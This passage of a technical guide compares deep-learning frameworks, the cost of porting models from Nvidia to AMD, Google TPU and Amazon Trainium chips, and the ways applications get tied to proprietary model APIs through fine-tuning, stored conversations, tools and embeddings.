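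Each framework's recent share depends heavily on who is counted. In *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of code from the data-science competition site Kaggle, PyTorch overtakes TensorFlow only in late 2023. Towards AI's *AI Framework Wars* gives PyTorch 70% of the research on Papers With Code, a site that linked papers to their code, up from 62% in 2022. The 2022 figure is well below the one from conferences that year. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML* cites a 2024 Linux Foundation report that put PyTorch's share of model training at 63%.

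IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), however, put TensorFlow six points ahead of PyTorch in one vote, although voters named PyTorch the leader in innovation. The poll measures brand reputation, so it is weak evidence of what people use. Hugging Face's decision three months earlier to drop TensorFlow is better evidence for a buyer, because it affects which models will run.

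### Who controls a framework

TensorFlow's users had no say when Google changed direction, but PyTorch's users have somewhat more protection. In 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, so Meta alone can no longer close the project or sell its name. Weights & Biases lists the new foundation's first board members as AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. By February 2026 the foundation had 33 member organisations, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026).

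Under PyTorch's published governance rules, a group of core maintainers settles technical disputes, and a lead maintainer decides when they cannot agree. A seat on the board therefore does not let a member decide what goes into the code.

Meta's employees still seem to do much of the central work on PyTorch. The PyTorch Foundation's *Core PyTorch Sessions at PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) lists 23 talks, of which 13 have at least one speaker from Meta, including nine of the ten on the compiler, the runtime and similar internals. Speakers from other companies, such as Huawei, Intel, AMD and Amazon, mostly describe how to make PyTorch work well on their own chips. Conference talks are only a rough guide to who writes the code, but they are more informative than the number of contributing organisations, which gives a company that fixed one bug the same weight as Meta. That number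 rose from 200 to 3,000 in two years, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcing the 2024 PyTorch Contributor Awards* (2024).

Funding for PyTorch's testing is also concentrated. Automatically testing every proposed change on many kinds of machine costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation's review of 2025 (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others. The foundation is trying to spread the cost more widely.

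If Meta lost interest in PyTorch, the licence would let anyone copy the code and develop it independently, which is known as forking. TensorFlow and JAX have similar licences. Forks can succeed. The developers of PyMC, a statistics library built on Theano, forked Theano and still maintain the result as PyTensor, though it serves a specialised group of users. A fork of PyTorch that kept the same tests would cost about $18 million a year, excluding engineers' salaries, and would need people who understand the compiler. The licence guarantees that today's version will remain available, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix security faults or support next year's chips.

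Google still leads the development of JAX. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) names Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the companies that build models with the framework. These companies have the resources to maintain a fork, and Google has strong reasons to keep JAX well maintained while its own models depend on it. But Google had the same reasons to maintain TensorFlow and still shifted its focus away from it.

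### What ONNX, safetensors and Keras 3 carry across

Three tools promise to make the choice of framework matter less. Each moves a different part of the project.

| Tool | What it carries | What it leaves behind | How a failure usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Weights, with their names and shapes | The code that uses them | A missing name or wrong shape, but sometimes no error |
| ONNX | Weights and the graph of operations | The training code | A crash, or a model that gives different answers |
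| Keras 3 | Model code that runs on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX | Code that calls one framework directly | An operation that fails on the second framework |

Safetensors is a file format for weights that, unlike PyTorch's older format, cannot contain hidden code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face reports that MLX, Apple's framework, can use safetensors files from Transformers directly. This works because someone has already written matching model code for MLX. Without such code, a team cannot run the model from the weights alone. The names of the weights may also differ from those the code expects. Feng and colleagues found that mismatched names or structure in the weights were among the most common root causes of failure, affecting nearly half of the 63 projects. An error message normally reveals a mismatch, but a square matrix has the same shape after transposing, so a mistake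 there can go unnoticed until someone compares the outputs.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) describes a model's whole calculation in a common set of operations and is mainly useful for running a finished model somewhere else. A converter replaces each of the framework's operations with its ONNX equivalent. Jajal and colleagues studied 200 converter failures and traced 74% of them to this step. The converter crashed in 56% of the failures and produced a wrong model in 33%.

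Those percentages describe bug reports, so they do not show how often conversions fail. Jajal and colleagues tested that by converting both the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of 1,761 published models. Hugging Face's own software stopped almost a quarter of the attempts before the converters could start. In 94% of the remaining 2,724 attempts, the model converted, loaded and gave matching answers. Only 20 models ran but gave different answers, by a very strict standard. Artificial networks that the researchers generated with odd combinations of operations did much worse. Only 51% of the PyTorch ones and 2% of the TensorFlow ones converted, loaded and gave matching answers.

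Conversion often includes a second step, quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and time. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) separated the effects of conversion and quantisation by converting four image classifiers and a text classifier with ONNX Runtime and three rival tools. All 34 conversions at strict full precision reproduced every one of the original model's decisions. Quantisation to eight-bit integers ruined some models outright, which any accuracy test would catch, but other damage was harder to see. One quantised version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of its answers. The accuracy loss was small because the quantised version corrected 102 of the original's errors while making 114 new ones.

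Rane's remedy takes little work. Before converting a model, the team picks the 200 training examples on which its top two answers had the closest scores, and afterwards it checks whether any of the model's answers to them changed. This test caught all 46 conversions that had altered at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no false alarms on exact conversions. The models were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models that write long answers.

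With Keras 3, a team writes its model once and chooses whether to run it on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. The team then depends on Keras, and any custom operation or training loop written directly in PyTorch stays tied to PyTorch. Ericsson's engineers consider code that runs on all three frameworks possible but fragile, and warn that maintaining a separate version for each multiplies the testing. That effort is hard to justify for a team with no definite plan to switch frameworks.

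### Questions to ask before choosing

PyTorch is the sensible default for a team that builds on published models. JAX makes more sense for one that trains large models on Google's chips or already has people who know it well. TensorFlow is now mainly a choice for those who have working TensorFlow systems, and they need not rush to rewrite a system that they will soon retire. These questions can change the answer in a particular case:

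- Which published models and libraries will the project need, and in which framework do their authors release them first?
- Which chips might the project use in the next few years? Google is preparing TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch on its chips, so a wish to use them may no longer settle the matter in favour of JAX.
- How long will the code last? A research project that ends in six months can ignore most of the risk that its framework will decline, but a product that must run for ten years cannot.
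- Who employs the people who maintain the parts the project relies on, and who pays for the testing?
- How much of the code needs to call the framework at all? Data preparation and evaluation can often stay outside it at little cost.
- Does an exported model still give the same answers? A team can try this with a small model in a few days, before it has much to lose.

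## Moving a model from Nvidia chips to another maker's chips

PyTorch runs on chips from AMD, Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, and moving a model that uses only common operations may require changing one line of code. How much more work is needed depends on how much of the project relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and how fast the model has to run on the new chip.

### Where CUDA enters

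The layer in the PyTorch example above multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch carries out that multiplication in five steps:

1. PyTorch translates the Python call into one of its standard tensor operations.
2. A dispatcher checks which device holds the tensors and passes the operation to the backend for that device.
3. The Nvidia backend calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines.
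4. cuBLAS chooses a kernel that suits the chip, the number format and the size of the matrices.
5. The CUDA runtime sends the kernel to the chip, which runs it on thousands of threads at once.

Translation and dispatch work the same way for every chip. The process first depends on CUDA when the backend calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, so a rival chip maker has to supply its own backend, matrix library, kernels and runtime.

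Larger projects use CUDA in more places. Engineers write custom kernels in CUDA C++ when the standard operations are too slow. Nvidia's NCCL library moves data between chips when a model is too large for one. Nvidia's debugging tools show where a program fails or wastes time, and engineers who know them well have to learn others after a move.

| | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
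| Device name in PyTorch | `cuda` | `cuda` | `tpu` | `neuron` |
| Compiler behind torch.compile | Inductor | Inductor | XLA | Neuron Compiler |
| Main languages for custom kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |

AMD kept the device name `cuda` so that existing PyTorch programs would run without edits. Google and Amazon use an official extension point in PyTorch that lets a chip maker add a device under its own name.

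A model's weights carry over unchanged because they are only numbers. Standard operations and PyTorch's own commands for dividing work among chips usually carry over too. Engineers have to rewrite custom CUDA kernels and any code that calls an Nvidia library directly.

A project can also depend on CUDA through other people's packages. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how this happened with LMCache, which stores a model's work on earlier text so that the model need not repeat it. One of LMCache's features relied on a kernel library that works only with CUDA, so developers had to rewrite three kernels before the feature could run on AMD's chips. AMD users also had to build LMCache from source code, while Nvidia users could install a ready-made package. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published the article, helped AMD produce a package, but the ordinary installation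 command still fetches the Nvidia version.

### A baseline from 2023

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, measured how much of each framework worked on a different kind of chip. They took the 20 most used functions from each framework and a random sample of the rest, leaving 63 from PyTorch, 65 from TensorFlow and 63 from JAX. They ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor (GPU) and on a v3-8 TPU, one of Google's tensor processing units.

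| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on the GPU | Failed wholly or partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% of 43 |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% of 51 |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% of 61 |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions compared, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU. The most common cause of failure was a missing kernel for the operation. Number formats caused more than 30% of PyTorch's failures. For example, a tensor on the TPU might be labeled double-precision when it held single-precision numbers.

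The slowdowns are a poor guide to how fast a whole model would run. Sorting took about 6,000 times as long (948 milliseconds, up from 0.16), but convolution, which accounts for most of the computation in many image models, took less than 1.5 times as long. The tests were very short, so fixed overhead such as compiling a kernel strongly affected the results. A training run spreads that overhead over many steps. Mince and colleagues also used an old version of PyTorch, 1.12, which had neither torch.compile nor the backends that Google and Amazon released in 2026.

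Their explanation for the gap between frameworks should stay true longer than the percentages. Google designed JAX around XLA, a compiler that produces instructions for TPUs and other chips, and JAX worked almost equally well on GPUs and TPUs. PyTorch's developers built it for GPUs, and a separate library added TPU support later. The functions tested differed between frameworks, so this wasn't a strict comparison. But JAX's results show that a framework can be portable if its designers plan for several kinds of chip from the start.

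### From PyTorch/XLA to TorchTPU

The separate library was PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020. It recorded a program's operations instead of running them immediately, then compiled the recording when the program needed a result. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists its failings. Programmers had to change their code to mark the parts for compilation, which was slow. The library also had no eager mode and lagged behind PyTorch's newer methods of dividing work among chips.

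PyTorch/XLA also required every chip to run identical code. Basile, Ko and colleagues point out in *TorchTPU* (2026) that one process in a PyTorch program often does a little extra work, such as writing a log. Engineers had to find and remove these differences.

Google began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team, and released it as open source on 20 October 2026. A programmer selects the TPU by changing `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`. TorchTPU runs operations eagerly, in one of three modes. In the slowest, the program waits for each operation to finish, which makes errors easy to trace. In the normal mode, the main processor continues while the TPU works. The third mode merges operations as the program runs, and Basile and colleagues report that it is 50% to more than 100% faster than the normal one. torch.compile gives the highest speed by passing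 the whole graph to XLA.

At its release, TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, and its developers had checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face ran on it. Those include the language, image and speech models that most teams would start from. But many of them presumably share a design, and a research project may need an unusual operation that TorchTPU lacks. The check also covered only whether the models ran, and Simpson says the one-line change will not give peak speed, because a model's dimensions and the way its engineers divided it among chips may suit a GPU better.

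### Amazon's TorchNeuron

Amazon released a similar backend for its Trainium chips on the same day. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows a training program whose only change is `.to('neuron')`. Compiled programs need one more line to select Amazon's compiler. TorchNeuron is open source but still a public beta, and it supports only the second and third generations of Trainium.

AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* explains that in eager mode, an operation with no version for Amazon's Trainium chips runs on the computer's main processor and produces a warning. The model still works, but each such operation is likely to slow it down. In compiled mode, an operation the compiler cannot handle normally stops compilation. Double-precision calculations run in single precision, which makes little difference to most neural networks but could matter in a scientific simulation.

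Inputs that vary in size cause more trouble. According to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), compiled programs need fixed sizes, and each new size triggers another compilation. A service that receives prompts of 1,000 different lengths could compile up to 1,000 times. The usual remedy is padding, which adds blank tokens until every prompt has one of a few standard lengths. A 600-token prompt padded to 1,024 tokens wastes 41% of the positions. TorchTPU has a similar weakness, which Basile and colleagues name as a main concern of their compiler team.

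Amazon may already have done much of this work for teams that only want to serve a well-known model. AWS (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3 among the models that the SGLang serving engine can run on Amazon's chips.

### AMD's ROCm, HIP and Triton

AMD's chips are GPUs, so they resemble Nvidia's much more than TPUs or Trainium do. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, which includes a programming language called HIP. AMD made HIP so similar to CUDA C++ that a tool can translate much of a program by changing names. For instance, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`.

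Assumptions about the hardware are harder to translate. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64. Suppose a CUDA kernel has each group add up one row of numbers, with the group size of 32 written into the code. After translation, an AMD group may cover two rows and mix their totals, or it may leave half its threads idle. In either case, the translated program may compile without errors or warnings.

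Triton, an open-source language, avoids some of this work. Engineers write a kernel in terms of blocks of data, and a compiler arranges the threads for an Nvidia or an AMD chip. They still have to choose block sizes, and the best choice on one chip can be poor on another. Triton kernels can also fail in real use. Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 ran on AMD's MI355X on the day the model was released if prompts were short. In long conversations, AMD's kernels, including some written in Triton, failed so badly that the standard version of vLLM was unusable in the first week.

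ROCm also lacked some functions that serving engines use on Nvidia chips. Until version 7.14, it had no call for copying many pieces of data between the GPU and main memory at once, so vLLM copied them one by one. This made it slow to keep old parts of a conversation in main memory. In tests of the model MiniMax M3, Nvidia's best configurations for more than 20 simultaneous sessions all used main memory this way, and none of AMD's did.

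AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's chips use slightly different eight-bit number formats, in which the same bits usually represent values that differ by a factor of two. vLLM's code for MiniMax M3 assumed Nvidia's format on every chip, so it misread the stored numbers on the MI300X until developers corrected the code.

AMD is catching up with Nvidia in supporting new models. Quilici and colleagues recall that it took months to match Nvidia's support for DeepSeek-R1, but for MiniMax M3, one of the more advanced serving methods worked on AMD's chips from the first day.

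### Porting with coding agents

Translating kernels is repetitive work with a clear test of success, so it suits coding agents. Chip makers have begun to supply agents with instructions for it. In May 2026, AWS expanded a set of instructions, called skills, that help agents port models to its chips and check the results (AWS, 2026). Cheaper translation would reduce one of the largest labour costs of switching chips.

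Agents do much less to reduce the work of checking ported code. Like the JAX rewrites that Feng and colleagues tested, a ported kernel can run and still compute the wrong numbers, and some faults appear only under heavy use. For example, AMD's kernel library used 32-bit numbers for positions in memory. Those numbers overflowed once a stored conversation history grew past a few gigabytes. Some kernels then read the wrong data without reporting an error, a fault that an agent testing only short prompts would have missed.

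### From a working port to a fast one

The matrix unit in recent TPUs, including the seventh generation, Ironwood, is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. If a matrix is too small to fill the grid, the compiler pads it with zeros, and the multipliers that receive the zeros do useless work. Language models divide attention among several "heads", each representing a token with a fixed number of values. If each head has 128 values, attention can use at most half of the grid. If each has 64, as in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the limit is a quarter.

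According to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), GPUs process matrices in smaller pieces and lose little at these sizes. Google has confirmed the loss at a head size of 128 in its own benchmarks. Basile and colleagues recommend heads of 128 or 256 values, which helps a laboratory designing a new model. A company that has downloaded finished weights cannot change the head size without further training, so it must accept the loss or find a kernel that packs the data more tightly.

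Other losses come from settings that engineers can change. Sail Research ran Google's Gemma 4 31B on the sixth-generation TPU and at first reached about 32% of the chip's theoretical speed when reading prompts, then about 63% after optimisation. Ibarra and colleagues report that processing attention data in smaller blocks raised a small model's output from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens a second. Both models worked before tuning, so a team that stopped there would have paid for more chips than it needed.

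This tuning takes skilled labour. Preparing the first large model for TorchTPU, Qwen3.5 397B, took hundreds of engineering hours. Ibarra and colleagues expect a model whose dimensions suit the TPU to need weeks of work, while one whose dimensions don't suit it needs new kernels before it can match its performance on a GPU.

The same shortage of engineers' time affects Nvidia's older chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Kimi K3's poor performance on the Hopper generation partly to the model's size and partly to a lack of tuned kernels. CUDA makes it likely that someone will tune a new model for Nvidia's latest chips, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will tune it for chips a customer bought three years ago.

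### How AMD and Google compare with Nvidia in use

SemiAnalysis has tested how cheaply each maker's chips can serve large open-weight models. Its August 2026 benchmark replayed 393 recorded coding-agent sessions, some with prompts of nearly a million tokens. SemiAnalysis compared value for money by dividing each system's speed by the estimated cost of owning and running it.

| Model | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips |
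|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with the B200 running vLLM until 21 August, then behind |
| Kimi K3 | Better value than the GB300 when responses took 40 to 60 seconds, using AMD's own engine |
| MiniMax M3 | Behind throughout |
| Qwen3.5 397B | More than 20 times slower at 90 tokens a second per user, with SGLang on both |
| GLM-5.3 | Up to five times worse value at 150 tokens a second per user with SGLang, but ahead of the GB300 on part of the range with AMD's own engine |

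These differences are too large and too uneven to come from the chips alone. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B200 overtook AMD's chip because developers improved vLLM, with no change to the hardware. Even when AMD's chip matched the B200 running vLLM, it trailed the B200 running SGLang. A customer should therefore compare complete systems on its own model, shortly before it buys. Software can also outweigh the price of the chips. On GLM-5.3, at 150 tokens a second with SGLang, Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper to use even if AMD's had been free, because the customer would still have had to pay for power and hosting.

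AMD's wins on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 depended on ATOM, a serving engine that AMD writes for its own chips. Quilici and colleagues say that most AI laboratories avoid ATOM in production because it lacks many features. A customer who adopts it replaces an engine that runs on several makers' chips with one that runs on AMD's, so part of the saving comes with a new dependence on AMD.

The September 2026 test compared Google's Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Ironwood's advantage was largest at 20 tokens a second per user, where it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited longer for an answer to begin, an average of 5.4 seconds on Ironwood against 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

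Ironwood was the slower chip over most of the range but came out ahead because its estimated cost was lower. The B200 was cheaper in a small part of the range, at median response times of around 30 seconds. The test also left out methods that favour Nvidia. All the chips used eight-bit numbers, although Nvidia's can also calculate with four-bit ones, which are faster but reduce quality somewhat. With separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, Nvidia's GB300 was about 30% better value than Ironwood at medium response times. Google had not yet optimised that method for outside customers.

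The TPU results came from a preview of TorchTPU running the one large model that Google's engineers had tuned for it. They show what a good port can achieve, but a customer with another model should expect less at first.

Such a saving pays for a port only if the firm processes enough tokens. Suppose a firm spends $500,000 on porting and tuning, and its costs match the test at 100 tokens a second per user. It saves $0.041 per million tokens compared with the B200, so it has to process about 12 trillion tokens to recover the money. Processing that many on the B200 would cost about $2.7 million. A firm with a smaller bill should stay with Nvidia unless someone else has already tuned the model. A large AI laboratory could recover the cost quickly.

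### A porting procedure

Basile and colleagues advise engineers to get a model running correctly before they tune it. A team can extend that advice into a procedure that reveals the expensive problems early:

1. Search the project and its packages for CUDA code, and check whether each piece has a version for the new chip.
2. Record the model's answers, speed and memory use on Nvidia chips, using real requests that include some of the longest.
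3. Run a small version of the model eagerly on one new chip. Compare the output of each layer with the original so that the first difference points to its cause.
4. Turn on compilation and try the full range of input lengths.
5. Move to several chips and test for hours at the expected load.
6. Measure the cost per answer and compare it with Nvidia's. Tune only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of the labour.

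Small numerical differences are normal, since the new chip may add numbers in a different order or round them differently. For a classifier, the team can use Rane's test for converted models. For a language model, the team should score the model's complete answers to the team's own questions.

| What engineers see | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that an operation ran on the main processor | The backend has no version for the chip | Use an equivalent operation or write a kernel |
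| Compilation stops at one operation | The compiler cannot translate it | Run that part eagerly or rewrite it |
| A long pause whenever a new input length arrives | The compiler is starting again | Pad inputs to a few standard lengths |
| Bad answers only with eight-bit numbers | The chips use different eight-bit formats | Convert the numbers to the new chip's format |
| Good answers to short prompts and bad ones to long prompts | A fault in stored context or memory positions | Update the kernels and repeat the test at full length |
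| Correct answers at a low speed | Matrix sizes or kernel settings that suit another chip | Profile the program and tune the slowest kernels |

A speed test can miss the worst of these faults. Quilici and colleagues describe one in SGLang, where one group of chips processed prompts and another generated answers. When the two groups divided the model differently, SGLang put stored context in the wrong place. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, the faulty version ran at full speed, but the model found a fact hidden in the prompt in only 2 of 128 cases. After the repair, it found the fact in all 128.

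### Whether a TPU or Trainium port creates a new tie

A customer that depends on Nvidia chips is tied to one chip maker but can rent the chips from many cloud providers. Trainium is available only from Amazon, so a customer that depends on it is tied to Amazon for both chips and cloud service. TPUs come mainly from Google, although large customers can now buy them as well as rent them. A customer that owns its TPUs is safe from rent increases but still relies on Google for new versions of the software.

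How closely the move ties users to the new vendor depends on what the engineers change. If they stay within standard PyTorch and select the device by name, the same program still runs on Nvidia's chips, and the port makes it easier to leave either vendor. JAX code is portable too. Google's *A Robust Open Ecosystem for All* (2024) announced a plug-in that runs it on Trainium, and named AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the other hardware partners.

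Custom kernels are the main source of new lock-in. A kernel written in NKI works only on Amazon's chips, and one tuned in Pallas for a TPU will need more work on other chips. Helion, a newer language from the PyTorch project, may reduce this problem because it can produce Pallas kernels for TPUs from code that also runs on GPUs. Model dimensions cause less lock-in. A head size of 256 suits TPUs and also runs well on GPUs, so a laboratory that chooses it for a new model can use either, though smaller heads can reduce the compute that attention needs on a GPU.

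The new vendor can also change its software and make customers port their models again. AWS (2025) announced that PyTorch 2.9 would be the last version it supported through PyTorch/XLA, and told customers who trained models that way to move to TorchNeuron. Customers with first-generation Trainium chips can't switch, because TorchNeuron doesn't support those chips. Google's customers have seen similar changes with vLLM, which first supported TPUs through PyTorch/XLA, then through a layer that translated PyTorch into JAX, and is now moving to TorchTPU.

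A team can limit both risks by keeping its Nvidia version working and testing every change on both kinds of chip. This takes chip time and some labour each month, but it lets the team return to Nvidia without a second port.

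## Building on a proprietary model: what ties an application to it

A company that rents a model through an API can ignore chips and kernels, but its application may come to depend on things that only the model's owner can supply. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, warn that vendors can lock developers in by bundling tools with a model, and that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move. The cost of moving depends on which of the vendor's features the application uses. A customer who switches vendors can take its prompts, which are only text, but not its fine-tuned model.

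### Fine-tuned models

Suppose the company with the document service uploads 5,000 answers that its lawyers have corrected. The vendor uses them to train a private version of its model, which then writes in the lawyers' style without long instructions. The company can send requests to this version but never receives its weights.

OpenAI promises customers exclusive use of their custom models. But Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, warns that customers generally won't get the weights to run elsewhere. A reply in *Download a fine tuned model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, says that Gemini models run only on Google's infrastructure. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*, Amazon stores customised Nova models in an area that its training service manages and encrypts with its own keys.

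A company that leaves keeps its 5,000 answers and can train another model on them, but it has to pay for the training and test the result. Until the new model is ready, it may have to return to longer prompts. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning helped the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80% and increase its monthly messages to job seekers from under a million to about 20 million. An 80% cut would shorten a 2,000-token prompt to 400 tokens. At 20 million messages a month and $1 per million tokens, going back to the long prompt would raise the cost of prompts from $8,000 to $40,000 a month. The real difference could well be smaller, because vendors often charge more per token for a tuned model and discount repeated text.

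A tuned model also lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the original model running. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists four OpenAI models that customers could fine-tune in November 2025: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026, and recommended only untuned models as replacements. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would follow on 14 January 2027. This gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

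OpenAI is also closing its self-service system for fine-tuning models. It shut out new customers in May 2026 and inactive ones in July, and the rest can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on that last day would work for about a week.

These customers will lose their tuned models even if they stay with OpenAI, so the weeks before a withdrawal are a good time to compare rivals.

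Some customers can also get the same model for longer from another seller. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announces more time for existing customers to train GPT-4o. Microsoft had already promised to keep running tuned models for a while after their retirement. Customers can therefore postpone the move, but they then depend on a single seller for a model from 2024.

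Customers of other vendors may never have been tied to a model by fine-tuning. According to the Future of Life Institute, in November 2025 Google offered fine-tuning for five Gemini models, but Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Conversation state and memory

A language model does not retain earlier messages, so each request has to include the conversation to date or point to a copy that the vendor has stored. OpenAI supports both methods. It keeps each response for 30 days by default, and an application can also create a conversation object, which has no such limit. If the application saves only the object's identifier, the customer has to export the conversations before switching vendors, because the identifier does not work with a rival's model.

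A customer that saves everything may still be unable to read some of it. OpenAI returns a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the application sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI also offers compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a much shorter encrypted item. In one of OpenAI's examples, this happens when the conversation reaches 200,000 tokens. OpenAI suggests that applications then leave the older messages out of later requests to keep those requests small. A careful developer will still keep the messages in their own database. If the application deletes them, the only remaining record of the early conversation may be an encrypted item that no other vendor's model can read.

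A gateway, software that sends requests to any of several models through one interface, doesn't remove this tie. TrueFoundry lists OpenAI as the only provider for which its gateway supports compaction.

A customer that has kept the full text loses much less. The new model can read the conversation from the beginning, but the customer pays full price for text the new vendor has not cached, and the new model has to repeat some of the old model's reasoning.

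Vendors can also store memory in a form that customers can easily take elsewhere. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent saves users' preferences, project conventions and past mistakes as ordinary text files, which the customer can read, edit and export through the API. Each file can hold up to 100 kilobytes and each store up to 2,000 files, so a full store is only about 200 megabytes of text. Another vendor's agent could read the same notes, although some may describe mistakes that only Claude makes.

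### Built-in tools and agent services

Vendors offer tools that run on their servers, such as web search, file search and code execution. If a company uses its vendor's file search, the vendor splits the documents into passages, creates the embeddings and chooses which passages the model sees. To leave that vendor, the company then has to build or buy a whole search system. If the company runs its own search and sends the results to the model, it can keep its search system unchanged when it switches vendors.

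The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, makes tools easier to move between models. The company sets up an MCP server, a program that offers a tool such as a search of its contracts. The server gives the application a list describing each tool and its inputs, and the application passes the list to the model. When the model needs a tool, it replies with the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The server works the same way with any model, so the company can keep it after a switch.

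OpenAI also supports MCP servers. When its service compacts a conversation, it keeps only the server's label. The application then has to supply the address and password again, so the customer has to store both. MCP cannot make two models equally good at deciding when to use a tool, so the customer still has to test that.

Agent services are harder to leave because they combine several ties in one product. The Assistants API, for example, stored conversations and ran tools for the customer. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the API on 26 August 2026, giving customers a year to move to two newer OpenAI interfaces. In June 2026 it gave about six months' notice that it would withdraw Agent Builder, prompts stored on its servers, and Evals, which customers used to test models. Customers of its video API also got about six months' notice, but no recommended replacement.

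Losing Evals is especially awkward for customers that want to leave, because they need a test set to compare the old model with the new one. They should keep the questions and accepted answers in their own files. However, some forced moves make customers less dependent on one vendor. For example, OpenAI advises users of stored prompts to move the text into their own code, where it will be easier to reuse with another vendor.

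### Request and output formats

Request formats tie an application to a vendor only weakly, because vendors copy each other's formats. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a program written with OpenAI's software kit can call Claude after the developer changes the web address, access key and model name. Ordinary messages and length limits then work as before, but some other features do not.

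| Part of an OpenAI request | What happens when the program calls Claude |
|---|---|
| A rule that tool inputs must follow a fixed structure | Anthropic's interface ignores the rule, so an input may have the wrong structure |
| A setting for how much the model should reason | The interface ignores it |
| An instruction in the middle of a conversation | The interface moves it to the start |
| Audio or an attached file | The request fails |
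| A request for JSON, a structured text format, without a full description of the fields | The request fails |
| Caching of repeated text | Unavailable, so long prompts cost more |

Ignored settings are more dangerous than failed requests, which are easy to notice and usually easy to fix. Suppose the document service asks for each answer in JSON with three fields: the text, the page number and whether the model found an answer. If one response in 500 left out the page number, a short trial might miss the error. The company can add a few lines to its own code to check every response and repeat the request if a field is missing, and this works with any model.

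Anthropic presents this interface as a way to test Claude, and directs customers to its own format for output with a guaranteed structure and for caching. So a customer that switches to Claude permanently will probably rewrite the code that calls the model. This is a small job if all the calls are in one place.

Some open models also accept requests in Anthropic's format, according to Modular, which sells software for running models. Modular warns that caching, extended reasoning and some tool options may not carry over. AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* describes similar compatibility for training. If OpenAI is about to retire a customer's tuned model, the customer may be able to reuse much of their training code to tune an open-weight model on Bedrock.

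### Embeddings

Embedding search compares lists of numbers. If every embedding has length 1, the similarity of a question **u** and a passage **v** is their dot product, **u** · **v**, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A score near 1 indicates a close match.

The comparison is meaningful only if both lists came from the same model or from models designed to match. Suppose model A represents a passage about contracts as (1, 0) and one about holidays as (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. Both models separate the two subjects equally well. The company switches to model B but keeps its stored embeddings from model A. When an employee asks about an agreement with a supplier, model B represents the question as (0.1, 0.995). The stored contract passage scores 0.1 and the holiday passage 0.995, so the search returns the holiday passage.

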